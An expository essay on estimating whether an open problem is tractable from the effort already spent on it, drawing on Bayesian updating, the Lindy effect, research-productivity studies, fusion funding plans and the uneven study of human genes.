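# Judging whether an open problem is tractable from the effort already spent on it

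## What the age of an unsolved problem does and does not show

An open problem is a stated question with a recognisable solution that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has found. Some have lasted for decades because they are hard and others because few people tried them, and the two kinds are difficult to tell apart without looking closely. Researchers choosing what to work on, and funders choosing what to pay for, can distinguish them better by asking how much work people have already done on each problem.

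Suppose problems A and B have both been unsolved for 60 years, and in that time researchers have spent the equivalent of 5 years of one person's full-time work on A and 5,000 on B. Judged by age alone, a further year of work would be as likely to solve one as the other, but the work already done suggests much better prospects for A. A may be an easy problem that hardly anyone attempted, whereas an easy B would almost certainly have been solved long ago. Neither record settles how hard the problem is, and A could be just as hard as B, with nobody having worked on it long enough to find out.

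### Terms

The word "recognisable" in the definition of an open problem matters because failure is informative only where people would have noticed success. A solution in mathematics is usually a proof or disproof that others can check, while in an empirical science it may be a prediction that measurements confirm. The rest of the definition concerns what people know. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test of AI systems on 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, treats a problem as open when the literature contains no complete solution, though an unpublished one may exist.

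Effort is work aimed at solving the problem, measured here in researcher-years. One researcher-year is one qualified person working on the problem full time for a year. Sixty mathematicians who each try for a month contribute five researcher-years, which is all that problem A ever received. Problem B received 5,000, equivalent to about 83 people working full time for 60 years.

A problem's difficulty is the total effort needed to solve it. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models it as a threshold, where work achieves nothing until the total reaches the threshold and the problem is solved. The essay admits that this is a simplification, since one researcher's year is not interchangeable with another's and people get lucky. It argues that we cannot estimate the difficulty of economical fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture beforehand, even to within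 an order of magnitude. Lagarias (2010) similarly writes in *The 3x+1 Problem* that the true difficulty of a mathematical problem becomes known only when, and if, somebody solves it.

Tractability is the chance that a given amount of further effort will solve a problem. It can be estimated in advance, but the estimate has to specify the amount of effort. B may be a poor bet for one person with a free year and a reasonable one for a programme that can supply another 5,000 researcher-years.

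Here, a problem is neglected if it has received little effort relative to what its importance would lead one to expect. A puzzle that nobody needs answered is not neglected just because it has received only five researcher-years of work. The literature on choosing between causes also uses other definitions. For example, *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* defines tractability as the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources solves, and treats neglectedness as falling when total spending rises, whatever the problem's importance.

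### How failure changes an estimate

The solution rate is the chance of solving a problem per unit of effort, given that it is still unsolved. A person who does not know the rate can still assign probabilities to its possible values. The prior is the set of probabilities assigned before looking at the record of failure, and the posterior is the set assigned afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows how failed attempts lower the chance that a problem is easy. Suppose 2,000 problems look alike from outside. Half are easy, with a solution rate of 1 in 10 per researcher-year, and half are hard, with a rate of 1 in 10,000. A problem picked at random has a 50% prior probability of being easy, and the first researcher-year has about a 5% chance of solving it. After 5 researcher-years on each problem, roughly 410 easy ones and perhaps one hard one have been solved. About 1,590 remain, of which 590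 are easy, so the posterior probability that a remaining problem is easy is 37%, and the next researcher-year has a 3.7% chance of solving it. After 5,000 researcher-years on each problem, no easy problems and about 600 hard ones remain, and the next researcher-year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving any one of them.

On these figures, a year spent on a problem with A's record is about 370 times as likely to succeed as a year spent on one with B's. The calculation does not use the 60 years, and no individual problem became harder over that time. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains the same thing with a radioactive substance of unknown half-life. The longer a particle survives, the more slowly we should expect it to decay, because we have learned more about its half-life, even though its physical properties have not changed.

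### Existence, effort and tools

Repeated attempts to solve a problem can fail because it has no solution, because solving it takes more effort than anyone has spent, or because it needs tools that do not exist yet. People often call all three kinds of problem "hard" without distinguishing them.

In a passage from his 1900 address, reproduced in *Hilbert's Challenge*, David Hilbert said he believed every mathematician shared his conviction that any definite problem allows either an answer or a proof that the answer sought is impossible. Kurt Gödel's 1931 results undermined that conviction by showing that any consistent logical system rich enough for elementary number theory leaves some propositions undecided. In practice, a search can be futile because its object does not exist. Lagarias recounts how Emil Post worked in 1920 and 1921 on "tag systems", simple rules for rewriting strings of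 symbols. Post looked for a procedure that would tell whether a given string eventually shrinks to nothing, but became discouraged and gave up. Forty years later Marvin Minsky proved that no such procedure exists for tag systems in general, and others soon extended the result to one of the classes Post had been unable to solve. Post was right to stop, because no amount of further work would have produced the procedure.

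The risk that an open problem has no solution depends on the form of the question. A conjecture that can be either proved or disproved nearly always has a solution, but a request for a particular object or method may not. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a collection of open problems of the second kind whose compilers estimate that between 10% and 40% are unsolvable.

A record of failure is most directly evidence of how much effort a problem needs. Under the threshold model, B's record means that its difficulty exceeds 5,000 researcher-years, and A's means that its difficulty exceeds 5. Neither figure gives an upper limit, so B could need 5,001 researcher-years or five million.

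Long failure with existing methods does not show whether new ones would work. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Erdős called the problem "hopeless", and Lagarias explains that Erdős used the word in a fairly exact sense, to mean that no known method gave any promise of solving it. That judgement applies only to the methods of the time. Similarly, lead can be turned into gold by nuclear physics but not by chemistry, so the alchemists' centuries of failure are no guide to how a nuclear physicist would fare.

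The opposite mistake is to assume that a famous problem needs a new theory because it has gone unsolved for decades. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even notoriously difficult problems may be solvable with a small adjustment to existing methods that everyone had missed. So the 5,000 researcher-years spent on B do not by themselves prove that B needs a new theory.

### Why years are a poor stand-in for effort

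Age is a popular measure because it is easy to find. *What makes a theorem interesting* (2026), which looks for ways to score mathematical results automatically, points out that lists such as the database of Erdős problems would give the date someone first posed a question, and hence how long it stayed open. The number of failed attempts is part of the community's history and can't be worked out from the date.

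Age does carry some information. The Lindy effect, the subject of Ord's paper, is the tendency of some things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. For example, a book that has been in print for 300 years will probably stay in print longer than one that has been in print for three. In one exact version, the median time remaining equals the time already elapsed. By that rule, a problem that has stood for 60 years has an even chance of standing for another 60, which is a defensible guess for somebody who knows nothing else about it. But the rule gives the same guess for A and B, because it uses only their age. Ord notes that a similar effect can hold for quantities other than time. If the rule is applied to effort instead of years, A has an even chance of being solved within another 5 researcher-years, and B within another 5,000.

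Age is also a poor proxy for effort because effort arrives in bursts. Lothar Collatz, who is usually credited with the conjecture, was writing down related questions in the 1930s, and others say he passed this one around by word of mouth at a congress in 1950. Around 1960 Shizuo Kakutani took it to Yale, where by his account, which Scientific American repeats, everybody worked on it for about a month and got nowhere. Chicago then did much the same. If "everybody" meant thirty people working full time, the month at Yale came to two and a half researcher-years, half of what A received in six decades. Yet Lagarias found no published mathematics on the problem before the early 1970s. It first reached print in 1971, appeared in six publications in 1972, including Martin Gardner's column, and then drew steady work that had grown to several hundred publications by 2010. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*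 (Evans, 2026) still used it in late November 2026 as an example of something easy to state and hard to prove. By then the problem was about 76 years old counting from the congress and 55 counting from the first printed version. A historian can argue for either age, but you can't tell from either that most of the written work belongs to the later period.

Whole fields take up particular questions and later drop them, and a dropped problem keeps getting older. Hilbert (1902), in *Mathematical Problems*, remarked that each age either solves the problems of the one before or casts them aside as profitless. *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020) gives more recent examples of fields changing focus. Differential geometry probably centred more on a few key conjectures in the 1980s than it did later, because geometers had by then proved several of them. Probability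 theory centred more on conjectures from the 1980s on, when new links with statistical physics supplied them.

The supply of researchers has also grown, so a recent decade usually contains more work than an early one. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, uses a growth rate of 4.3% a year, the average for the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. If work on a problem grew at that rate for 60 years, the last year would bring twelve times the effort of the first, and half of the total would fall within the final fifteen years. At the same rate, the next sixteen years or so would bring as much effort as the previous 60. This growth undermines the Lindy rule in calendar time. Ord shows that the Lindy effect survives when the yearly chance of an ending rises as a fixed power of time, but disappears when that chance rises exponentially,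 and steady percentage growth is exponential.

The unit used to measure past effort can change a forecast substantially. Davidson estimated the probability that AI able to match people at virtually any cognitive task would arrive by 2036, based on little more than the failure to build it between 1956 and 2020. His central estimate was 4% when he measured that failure in calendar years. It rose to 8% when he counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, because by his preferred measure the field was growing at about 11% a year. The two methods would have given the same estimate if the field had grown at 4.3% a year.

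Problems of similar age on the same list may have received very different amounts of effort. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, has objected to treating them as a uniform test, partly because the effort previously spent on them varies so much; many of those that AI systems have solved were obscure. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* (2026), which come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, are all formally open too, and most have probably received little attention. A list of open problems is likely to contain many neglected problems and a few that people have worked on extensively, and the dates don't show which are which.

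### The order of the steps

Judging a problem by its record takes five steps, and their order matters because the later steps depend on the results of the earlier ones.

1. Estimate the effort in researcher-years. A rough figure is enough to begin with, since the gap between A and B is a factor of a thousand and an error of a factor of three would not close it.
2. Find out why the effort was low or high. A's five researcher-years might mean that nobody noticed the problem. They might also mean that sixty experts each looked for a month, saw no way in and left, in which case their departure is evidence about the problem as well.
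3. Calculate the update, from a prior over difficulty to a posterior that takes the failures into account. This includes the possibility that no solution exists, which gains probability as failures accumulate.
4. Adjust for approaches and tools. If all of B's 5,000 researcher-years went into variations on one idea, they rule out less than the total suggests, and work that predates an important new method may say little about attempts that use it.
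5. Compare the answer with a base rate, meaning how often problems with a similar history went on to yield to a similar amount of work. One could start here and use the base rate as the prior. For many open problems, though, it is hard to say which past problems are comparable, and a doubtful comparison does less damage as a check on a finished estimate than as its foundation.

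## Estimating how much effort a problem has received

Hardly anyone records the researcher-years spent on an open problem, so estimates usually rely on papers and citations, the number of active researchers, funding, and computing time. One can also ask specialists how many people have made a serious attempt. Estimates based on these measures can differ severalfold for the same field in the same years.

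### What each measure leaves out

Papers are the easiest sign of effort to count, and counting them is a reasonable start when a problem has its own literature. But the count includes only attempts that produced something publishable, and a single paper may represent two weeks of work or three years. Citations are a weaker guide. A paper can cite a famous conjecture in its opening paragraph and then prove something else, so citations mostly reflect how well known a problem is.

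Counts of active researchers depend on who qualifies. A list of number theorists includes people who don't work on the Goldbach conjecture, and somebody who gives the problem two weeks a year counts the same as somebody who does nothing else. Head counts also treat everyone as equally able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this overstates how fast effort has grown. The share of the American labour force employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and the newcomers may be less productive than the people already there. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. They estimate that average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, so that 100 researchers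 in 2017 supplied about as much effort as 51 did in 1960. This estimate depends on the assumption that pay reflects research ability.

Funding includes the equipment and support staff that a head count omits, and it is a good measure of effort for a large experimental programme with its own budget. It is less useful for pure mathematics, because a university pays a number theorist to teach as well as to do research, and its accounts do not show how much time went into one conjecture.

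Machines log computing time exactly. However, a project can use a great deal of it checking a conjecture case by case without anyone attempting a proof, and an hour on a modern processor does far more than an hour on one from the 1990s. No fixed rate converts processor hours into researcher-years, so reporting the two separately is safer than adding them.

Of these measures, only specialists' reports cover attempts that nobody wrote up. The research group Epoch AI collected such reports for its list of open problems. But specialists forget, know mainly about their own circle, and disagree about what makes an attempt serious. Their reports can also be vague. For example, Kakutani recalled that "everybody" at Yale worked on the Collatz conjecture for a month, which could mean ten people or thirty, a threefold difference in the estimated effort.

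### Turning spending into researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found a way to express research spending in units of people in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. (This Bloom is the economist Nicholas Bloom, not the mathematician who runs the Erdős website.) They wanted to know whether a given amount of research produces less progress than it used to, so they needed a measure of effort that they could compare across decades.

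Bloom and colleagues divide a year's research spending by the average income that year of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which they use as the wage of a highly educated worker. The result is the effective number of researchers, meaning the number of people the money could have hired. A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when such a worker earns $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs 40 people and spends the rest on equipment. Bloom and colleagues follow the growth of this yearly figure, but adding it up over the life of a problem gives a total in researcher-years.

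Dividing research spending by wages works better than correcting it for inflation. Pay tends to rise faster than prices, so a team of constant size costs more in real terms every decade, and a series corrected only for inflation would show effort growing when it had not. Dividing by wages also partly adjusts for talent, because less able researchers should earn less and therefore count for less. But Bloom and colleagues concede that the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. In that case, their wage series rises too slowly and their count of researchers rises too fast.

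One case Bloom and colleagues study is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate, about 35% a year, held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers working to sustain it rose 18-fold, according to spending data from 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity, the progress made per researcher, fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

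The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so by the end of the period most of its research may have had little to do with chip density. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors, they found that effort rose by a factor of 8. A broader count gave 26. Counting Intel alone gave 347, because in 1971 Intel did only 0.4% of the research and firms such as Fairchild did much of the rest. Similarly, someone estimating the effort spent on an open problem will miss most of the early work if they look only at the groups that are prominent today, since many of the people who did it have left the field.

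Bloom and colleagues lacked usable spending figures for cancer, so they counted publications. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for papers indexed under the heading for tumours. Between 1975 and 2006, the yearly number of these papers rose 3.5-fold, while the number reporting clinical trials rose 14.1-fold. The choice of which papers to count therefore changed the estimated growth in effort fourfold. The researchers measured progress in years of life saved through lower cancer mortality. Research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 when they measured effort by all publications, and by 4.8 when they counted only those reporting trials.

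The choice of which research to count can even reverse a conclusion. In one study of crop yields, effort on cotton rose 10.6-fold between 1969 and 2009 if only research on the seeds counts, and research productivity fell. If research on protecting the crop from pests and weeds counts too, effort rose 1.7-fold and productivity rose.

### Later criticism

Much of the later argument about this work concerns how to measure ideas rather than effort. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the Moore's Law result assumes each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. Both calculations use the same 18-fold rise in effort.

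Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, also change the measure of output. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research spending had risen, while the growth in firms' labour productivity that patents do not explain had declined. Asterisk magazine, describing a 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977, though with enough variation that the true change might be zero. If Fort and colleagues are right, effort grew much as Bloom and colleagues say it did, and the difficulty is in turning inventions into growth.

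Guzey and colleagues do challenge the effort figure itself. They halve the patent-weighted factor of 8, assuming that semiconductor research has spread into products unrelated to chip density, such as solar cells and sensors. They then suppose that the typical researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the most talented people moved into software, and that this cut the ideas each researcher produced by a factor of four, which removes the rest of the increase. A further allowance for firms growing older and more bureaucratic leaves effort at half its 1971 level. They present this as a hypothetical exercise and think it implausible that the number of researchers needed really stayed constant. The size of the talent adjustment looks especially doubtful beside Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, which covers American research as a whole and amounts to a factor of two over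 a longer period. Still, the exercise shows how a few debatable adjustments, each a factor of two or four, can together change the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

Deciding what counts as work on an open problem deserves as much care as the arithmetic. It is worth making the estimate twice, once with a narrow definition and once with a broad one, and keeping both answers.

### Unpublished attempts and work on other things

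Researchers rarely publish failures. A mathematician who spends three months on a conjecture and makes no progress usually has nothing to submit, and journals have little reason to print failed ideas. Lagarias found no published mathematics on the Collatz conjecture from the period that includes the months at Yale and Chicago, so anyone counting papers would estimate the effort in that period as zero.

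Leaving out failed attempts can only make a problem look more neglected than it is, and therefore more tractable. The undercount is probably worst for problems that are easy to state, because they attract many people who try for a few weeks and give up. It should be smaller where partial results are publishable, or where an attempt needs a large instrument that someone had to fund.

Much of the work relevant to a problem was aimed at something else. Bloom and colleagues give the example of progress in an unrelated branch of materials science that leads to a better chip. Such work doesn't count as effort here, because nobody did it to solve the problem. But a solution can depend on it, and will then seem to have taken less work than it did. Anyone making a careful estimate should therefore list it separately. Adding it to the total would be misleading, because people working on something else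 could easily have missed a solution that a deliberate search would have found.

A total in researcher-years also says nothing about duplication, as when ten people fail with the same idea.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a search turns up 40 papers on a problem, each with two authors who each spent a quarter of a year on the paper. The published effort is 40 × 2 × 0.25 = 20 researcher-years. If there were also one to four years of failed, unpublished attempts for every published year, the total effort is two to five times as large, or 40 to 100 researcher-years.

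That range allows for only one source of error. A quarter of a year per author is a guess, and the true figure could plausibly be an eighth or a half. A search by the problem's name will also miss papers that use different terminology and pick up others that mention the problem only in passing, so the number of relevant papers might be 20 or 80. Using the lowest value for every factor gives 10 researcher-years, and using the highest gives 400.

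The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the extremes exaggerate the uncertainty. Because the errors multiply, they are easier to combine as logarithms. The time per author and the number of papers could each be out by a factor of 2 either way, and the multiplier for unpublished work by a factor of about 1.6 around a middle value of 3.2. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.69, 0.69 and 0.46. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.08, or a factor of 2.9 either way. The middle estimate is about 63 researcher-years, with a range of roughly 20 to 190.

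So the result spans nearly a factor of ten, even though each guess looked reasonable. If one mistaken judgement, for example about who was working on the problem, affects several of the inputs, the true range is even wider. Quoting a single figure of 63 would hide this uncertainty. The range is narrow enough to distinguish the problem from one with 5 researcher-years behind it or one with 5,000, but not from one whose middle estimate is 150.

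Counting the attempts that specialists remember can narrow the range. If they recall about 30 serious attempts, each lasting from a few months to a year, the total is between 8 and 30 researcher-years. The upper half of the first range is then hard to believe unless many attempts happened outside their circle.

### Fusion power: planned and actual effort

Nuclear fusion is a useful test because its planners wrote down how much effort they thought it would take. The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* in 1976. The plan was to build a demonstration reactor that would hold the hot fuel in place with magnets, produce electricity and lead directly to commercial designs. It sets out five levels of funding, which it calls Logics. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 to the year the reactor would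 start. The yearly averages are calculated from ERDA's totals.

| Level | Policy | Total cost | Average per year | Reactor operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary steady level | None given | None given | Possibly never |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | $16.2 billion | $580 million | 2005 |
| Logic III | Aggressive (the reference case) | $15.5 billion | $740 million | 1998 |
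| Logic IV | Accelerated, with many problems tackled in parallel | $14.8 billion | $920 million | 1993 |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million | 1990 |

From Logic II to Logic IV, the date moves twelve years earlier while the total cost stays near $15 billion. ERDA was in effect treating fusion as a fixed amount of work that the country could do quickly or slowly. Logic V costs more because the work is done faster. Logic I is the exception, because ERDA thought work at that pace might never produce a practical power system.

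The programme had $159 million in 1976, and the four faster schedules required between about $300 million and $650 million by 1978. In the 2025 financial year, the main federal programme for fusion energy had $790 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). American prices have risen roughly four- to fivefold since 1978, depending on the index, so the 2025 budget is worth $160 million to $200 million in the 1978 dollars ERDA used. That is little more than the 1976 budget and about a quarter of Logic III's yearly average.

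Comparing single years can mislead, though. After inflation, the 2025 budget is more than four times that of 1971, when the government spent about $30 million. A proper total would add up every year's budget, but assuming that every year from 1978 to 2025 matched 2025 gives a rough bound. The United States would then have spent $8 billion to $10 billion in 1978 dollars over 48 years, between half and two-thirds of the Logic III total, which covered 21 years. Some of the money also went to other purposes. In 1996 the government reorganised the programme around plasma science and dropped its schedule for a demonstration plant by about 2025.

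No demonstration reactor exists in 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists three requirements for practical fusion: heating the fuel past its ignition point, sustaining the reaction until it releases more energy than the total put in, and converting that energy into a useful form. It credits one project with the first and part of the second. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it had directly used to create it. It has repeated this several times, in bursts of less than a nanosecond. The facility exists mainly for research on nuclear weapons, so the best-known success in fusion came from work outside the energy programme that ERDA was planning. Only one machine had produced net energy by late August, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland,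 2026), an article on the blog of Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The private company expects its magnetic machine, SPARC, to be the next.

Fusion's missed dates are excusable because funding fell short. ERDA forecast a reactor for 1998 on the condition that the money arrived. People who cite fusion as a technology that is always 30 years away often count the years that have passed, when they should measure the effort spent.

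The money might not have been enough. ERDA's dates depended on good results in physics and engineering as well as on funding, and nobody has tested its $15 billion estimate. ERDA also put the American share of the world's fusion effort at about a third, measured in years of work, and said that international coordination kept national programmes from repeating each other's work. If that share had held, the rough bound above would imply a worldwide total of $23 billion to $29 billion, well above what ERDA thought one country needed to spend.

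An estimate that used only government budgets would now miss most of the new money going into fusion, which comes from private investors. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey in which fusion companies reported raising $2.2 billion in 2025, nearly three times the federal programme's budget, and almost $9 billion since 2021. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in August 2026, after $863 million the year before. Most of the surveyed companies expect a commercially viable plant by 2035. Whether they are right depends on how much work remains. If fusion's difficulty is as hard to estimate as the Global Priorities Project argues, ERDA's $15 billion could have been $150 billion, and we cannot rule out either figure from the spending so far.

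## Finding out why a problem received little effort

Researchers pick problems partly by guessing which ones they can solve, so the fact that problem A received only five researcher-years could be a sign that it is hard, even before looking at how the attempts went. How strong a sign it is depends on why so few researchers worked on it.

### The odds calculation

Call a problem tractable if the effort on offer, say two researcher-years, would have a good chance of solving it, and intractable otherwise. Learning that the problem received little effort changes the odds of tractable to intractable as follows:

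posterior odds = prior odds × P(little effort given tractable) / P(little effort given intractable)

Suppose experts leave alone 20% of the tractable problems they come across and 60% of the intractable ones. Out of 100 problems of each kind, 20 tractable and 60 intractable ones would then receive little effort. Someone who thought a problem had a 50% chance of being tractable should therefore lower that to 25% after learning that experts left it alone.

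If the experts never came across the problem, its difficulty isn't why they didn't work on it. The ratio of the two probabilities is then near 1, so the odds barely change.

Often nobody is sure whether the experts noticed the problem. Suppose they miss half of all problems in a field, regardless of difficulty, and choose among the other half as before. Then 60% of tractable problems receive little effort (the 50% that nobody noticed, plus a fifth of the rest), compared with 80% of intractable ones. If a problem was equally likely to be tractable or intractable at the outset, learning that it received little effort lowers the probability that it is tractable only to 43%. If the experts miss nine problems in ten, the probability falls only to 49%. Neglect is therefore weak evidence of difficulty in a field that has far more problems than people.

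The same figures imply that experts take up 80% of the tractable problems they see and 40% of the intractable ones. The odds that a problem they took up is tractable are therefore 2 to 1, before accounting for their failures.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to measure. It is also easy to count the same fact twice. If sixty experts each tried A for a month and failed, those months belong in the calculation about failed attempts. Their decision to stop adds evidence only if they had another reason for it, such as seeing that every standard method runs into the same obstacle.

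### Four causes and their signs

Obscurity barely changes the odds that a problem is tractable. An obscure problem typically appears in only one or two papers, has no standard name, and is unfamiliar even to specialists in closely related areas. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure in this way.

Experts who avoid a problem because they think it is hopeless know it well. They can usually explain quickly why the standard methods fail, and they warn students off it. The ratio is then well below 1, and how far below depends on how good their judgement is. Their judgement can also be out of date, since people may keep repeating a verdict like Erdős's on the Collatz conjecture after the methods have changed.

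When a problem has received little effort because tools or data are missing, plenty of people still want the answer, and work on similar problems goes ahead wherever the tools and data exist. Effort jumps soon after someone supplies what was missing. Such a problem may be close to impossible this year and routine in five years, so an estimate of its tractability should include the date it was made.

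If specialists think they could solve a problem but would not give it to a student, it has probably received little effort because the rewards are poor. The work may be slow, fall between two fields, or lead to a result that no leading journal would publish. Here too the ratio is usually near 1, and it can exceed 1 if people skip the problem because it looks too routine to earn credit.

### Attention to human genes

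Genetics is a good place to look for these causes because it contains roughly 20,000 versions of the same open problem. For each human protein-coding gene, biologists want to know what the protein it encodes does. The number of papers about a gene roughly measures the effort it has received.

Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, searched PubMed for papers on the 518 human protein kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many drug targets. Until 2002, when biologists published a full list of the family, 50 kinases accounted for 84% of the literature. The same 50 accounted for 77% between 2003 and 2008 and 74% in 2009, when the 300 least-studied kinases accounted for 5%. Aled Edwards, one of the researchers, was the lead author of a short version in *Nature*, *Too many roads not taken*.

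Little has changed since. In *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly the literature covers proteins. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every protein receives the same attention and 1 when one protein receives all of it. It was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The attention a protein had received by 2013 strongly predicted how it would rank over the next nine years, with a correlation of 0.94.

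*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that, in the early literature, researchers ignored genes that genome-wide experiments had linked to the disease, unless biologists had already studied those genes heavily for other reasons. This happened even though a new disease, for which no one had yet settled on genes to study, might have redirected attention.

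### Whether the neglected genes mattered

One defence of this pattern is that biologists had already found the important genes. A commentary in Healthy Debate, a Canadian publication, calls that argument face-saving, because genetic studies now link many of the unstudied genes to disease.

Researchers sometimes neglect a problem partly because it matters less. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined data on human genes from 36 sources. They found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or evidence that people tolerate damage to the gene poorly. But the most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention. Neglect was therefore some evidence that a gene mattered less, but importance alone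 did not explain the gap in attention.

Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, tested neglected genes. They built a database, the "Unknome", that scores proteins by how much biologists know about them. They chose genes for low-scoring proteins that humans share with fruit flies, and used RNA interference, which turns down a gene's activity, to see what happened to the flies. They began with 358 genes, and in 162 cases the flies died or nearly all failed to emerge as adults. Other researchers then reported that some fly lines in the collection they used carried a harmful genetic insertion. After removing those lines, Rocha and colleagues had 260 genes, of which 62 appeared essential for survival. They tested the other 198 for effects on fertility, wing growth, movement, resistance to stress and the handling of damaged proteins, and found some effect for 59 of them.

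Nearly half of the 260 genes therefore seemed to have effects that the tests could detect, and Rocha and colleagues conclude that the genes should not have been neglected. They are probably right about many of them. But when they retested seven of the effects by disabling the genes with CRISPR, a more precise method, they confirmed only four, so the figure is probably somewhat high. They had also picked only genes that occur in at least 80% of available animal genomes. Evolution tends to preserve genes that matter, so the result may not hold for neglected genes in general.

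Work on mice gives similar results. *Identification of genetic elements in metabolism by high-throughput mouse phenotyping* describes a screen that found 974 genes with strong effects on metabolism. In mice, 429 of them had no previously known link to metabolism, and 51 had no known function.

A gene may matter even if disabling it has no visible effect. When biologists first disabled genes in mice, they were surprised that many of the animals looked normal. The biologist Lewis Wolpert would respond by asking whether anyone had taken the mouse to the opera. *Dedicated transcriptomics combined with power analysis lead to functional understanding of genes* recounts this question, which helped persuade the field that it needed a much wider range of tests. Similarly, a problem that people dismissed after a quick look may still matter.

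### Whether they were hard to study

Stoeger and colleagues also tried to predict how many papers had been published on each gene, using 430 physical, chemical and biological features. Their model ranked genes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual paper counts. Just 15 of the features did almost as well. These included how much of the protein cells make, how many tissues use the gene, and how long the gene is. Scientists suspected that all three affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in animals such as mice and flies raised the correlation to 0.87. Biologists had concentrated on the genes that were easiest to study with the methods they had.

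Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, found that difficulty may still partly explain why some genes are little studied. They compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. The less-studied genes tend to be less active, with a median level about a quarter as high, and are more often active only in particular tissues. Many also evolved more recently, so standard laboratory animals may have no equivalent. Evolution has tolerated somewhat more change in them, which suggests that they are also slightly less important. However, the sample left out genes with fewer than ten papers, so it does not cover the most neglected ones.

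By contrast, Pandey, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, found few biological differences among about 650 genes that are highly active in the brain and much less active elsewhere. The top 5% of these genes accounted for about two-thirds of the neuroscience literature on the set, and the bottom half for 1%. Yet little-studied genes were linked by their activity to as many other genes as well-studied ones were. The 100 best-studied genes did, however, have more than twice as many recognised protein domains, the building blocks that give biologists a first clue to function.

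The effect of missing tools is clearest in nuclear receptors, a family of 48 human proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did. Companies tried to make chemical probes, compounds that switch a receptor on or off, for the whole family, but succeeded for only some. Isserlin and colleagues found that by 2009 all of the 19 most-studied receptors had a good probe that anyone could buy, but only 2 of the other 29 did. Attention to a receptor tended to rise when its probe came out.

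Isserlin and colleagues concede that they cannot separate cause from correlation. The companies tried the whole family, so the receptors without probes may be the ones for which probes are hard to make. A tool can therefore be missing because nobody tried to make it or because nobody could, and only the first reason leaves the odds that the problem is tractable roughly unchanged.

A gene's role can remain unclear even after researchers detect its effect. Rocha and colleagues traced one neglected gene to Notch signalling, a system cells use to coordinate development, but the gene's precise role remains unknown. Even in fission yeast, which is much simpler than a fly, 616 of 5,058 protein-coding genes still had no known role in December 2025, according to *PomBase in 2026*.

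### Habit and rewards

Pandey and colleagues found that well-studied and neglected brain genes differed most sharply in when they were discovered. Half of the well-studied genes were in sequence databases by 1988, but it took until 2002 for half of the neglected ones to be there. They call this a bandwagon effect, in which early papers attract later ones. The neglected group was also shrinking more slowly. About 25 genes a year received their first neuroscience paper between 1991 and 2000, but only about six a year did in the last five years of the study. The bandwagon effect could explain the slowdown, but so could difficulty, if biologists had studied the easier genes first.

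Isserlin and colleagues blame the way science is funded. Grant applicants have to show preliminary results and relate their work to existing knowledge, which is hard to do for a protein that nobody has studied. Edwards told The Scientist that nobody makes tools for such proteins either, because there is no commercial value in it and because scientists justify a project by the protein's importance, which nobody can show without the tool. He called this a "circular argument". A lack of tools and poor rewards can thus perpetuate each other, even when the underlying problem is easy.

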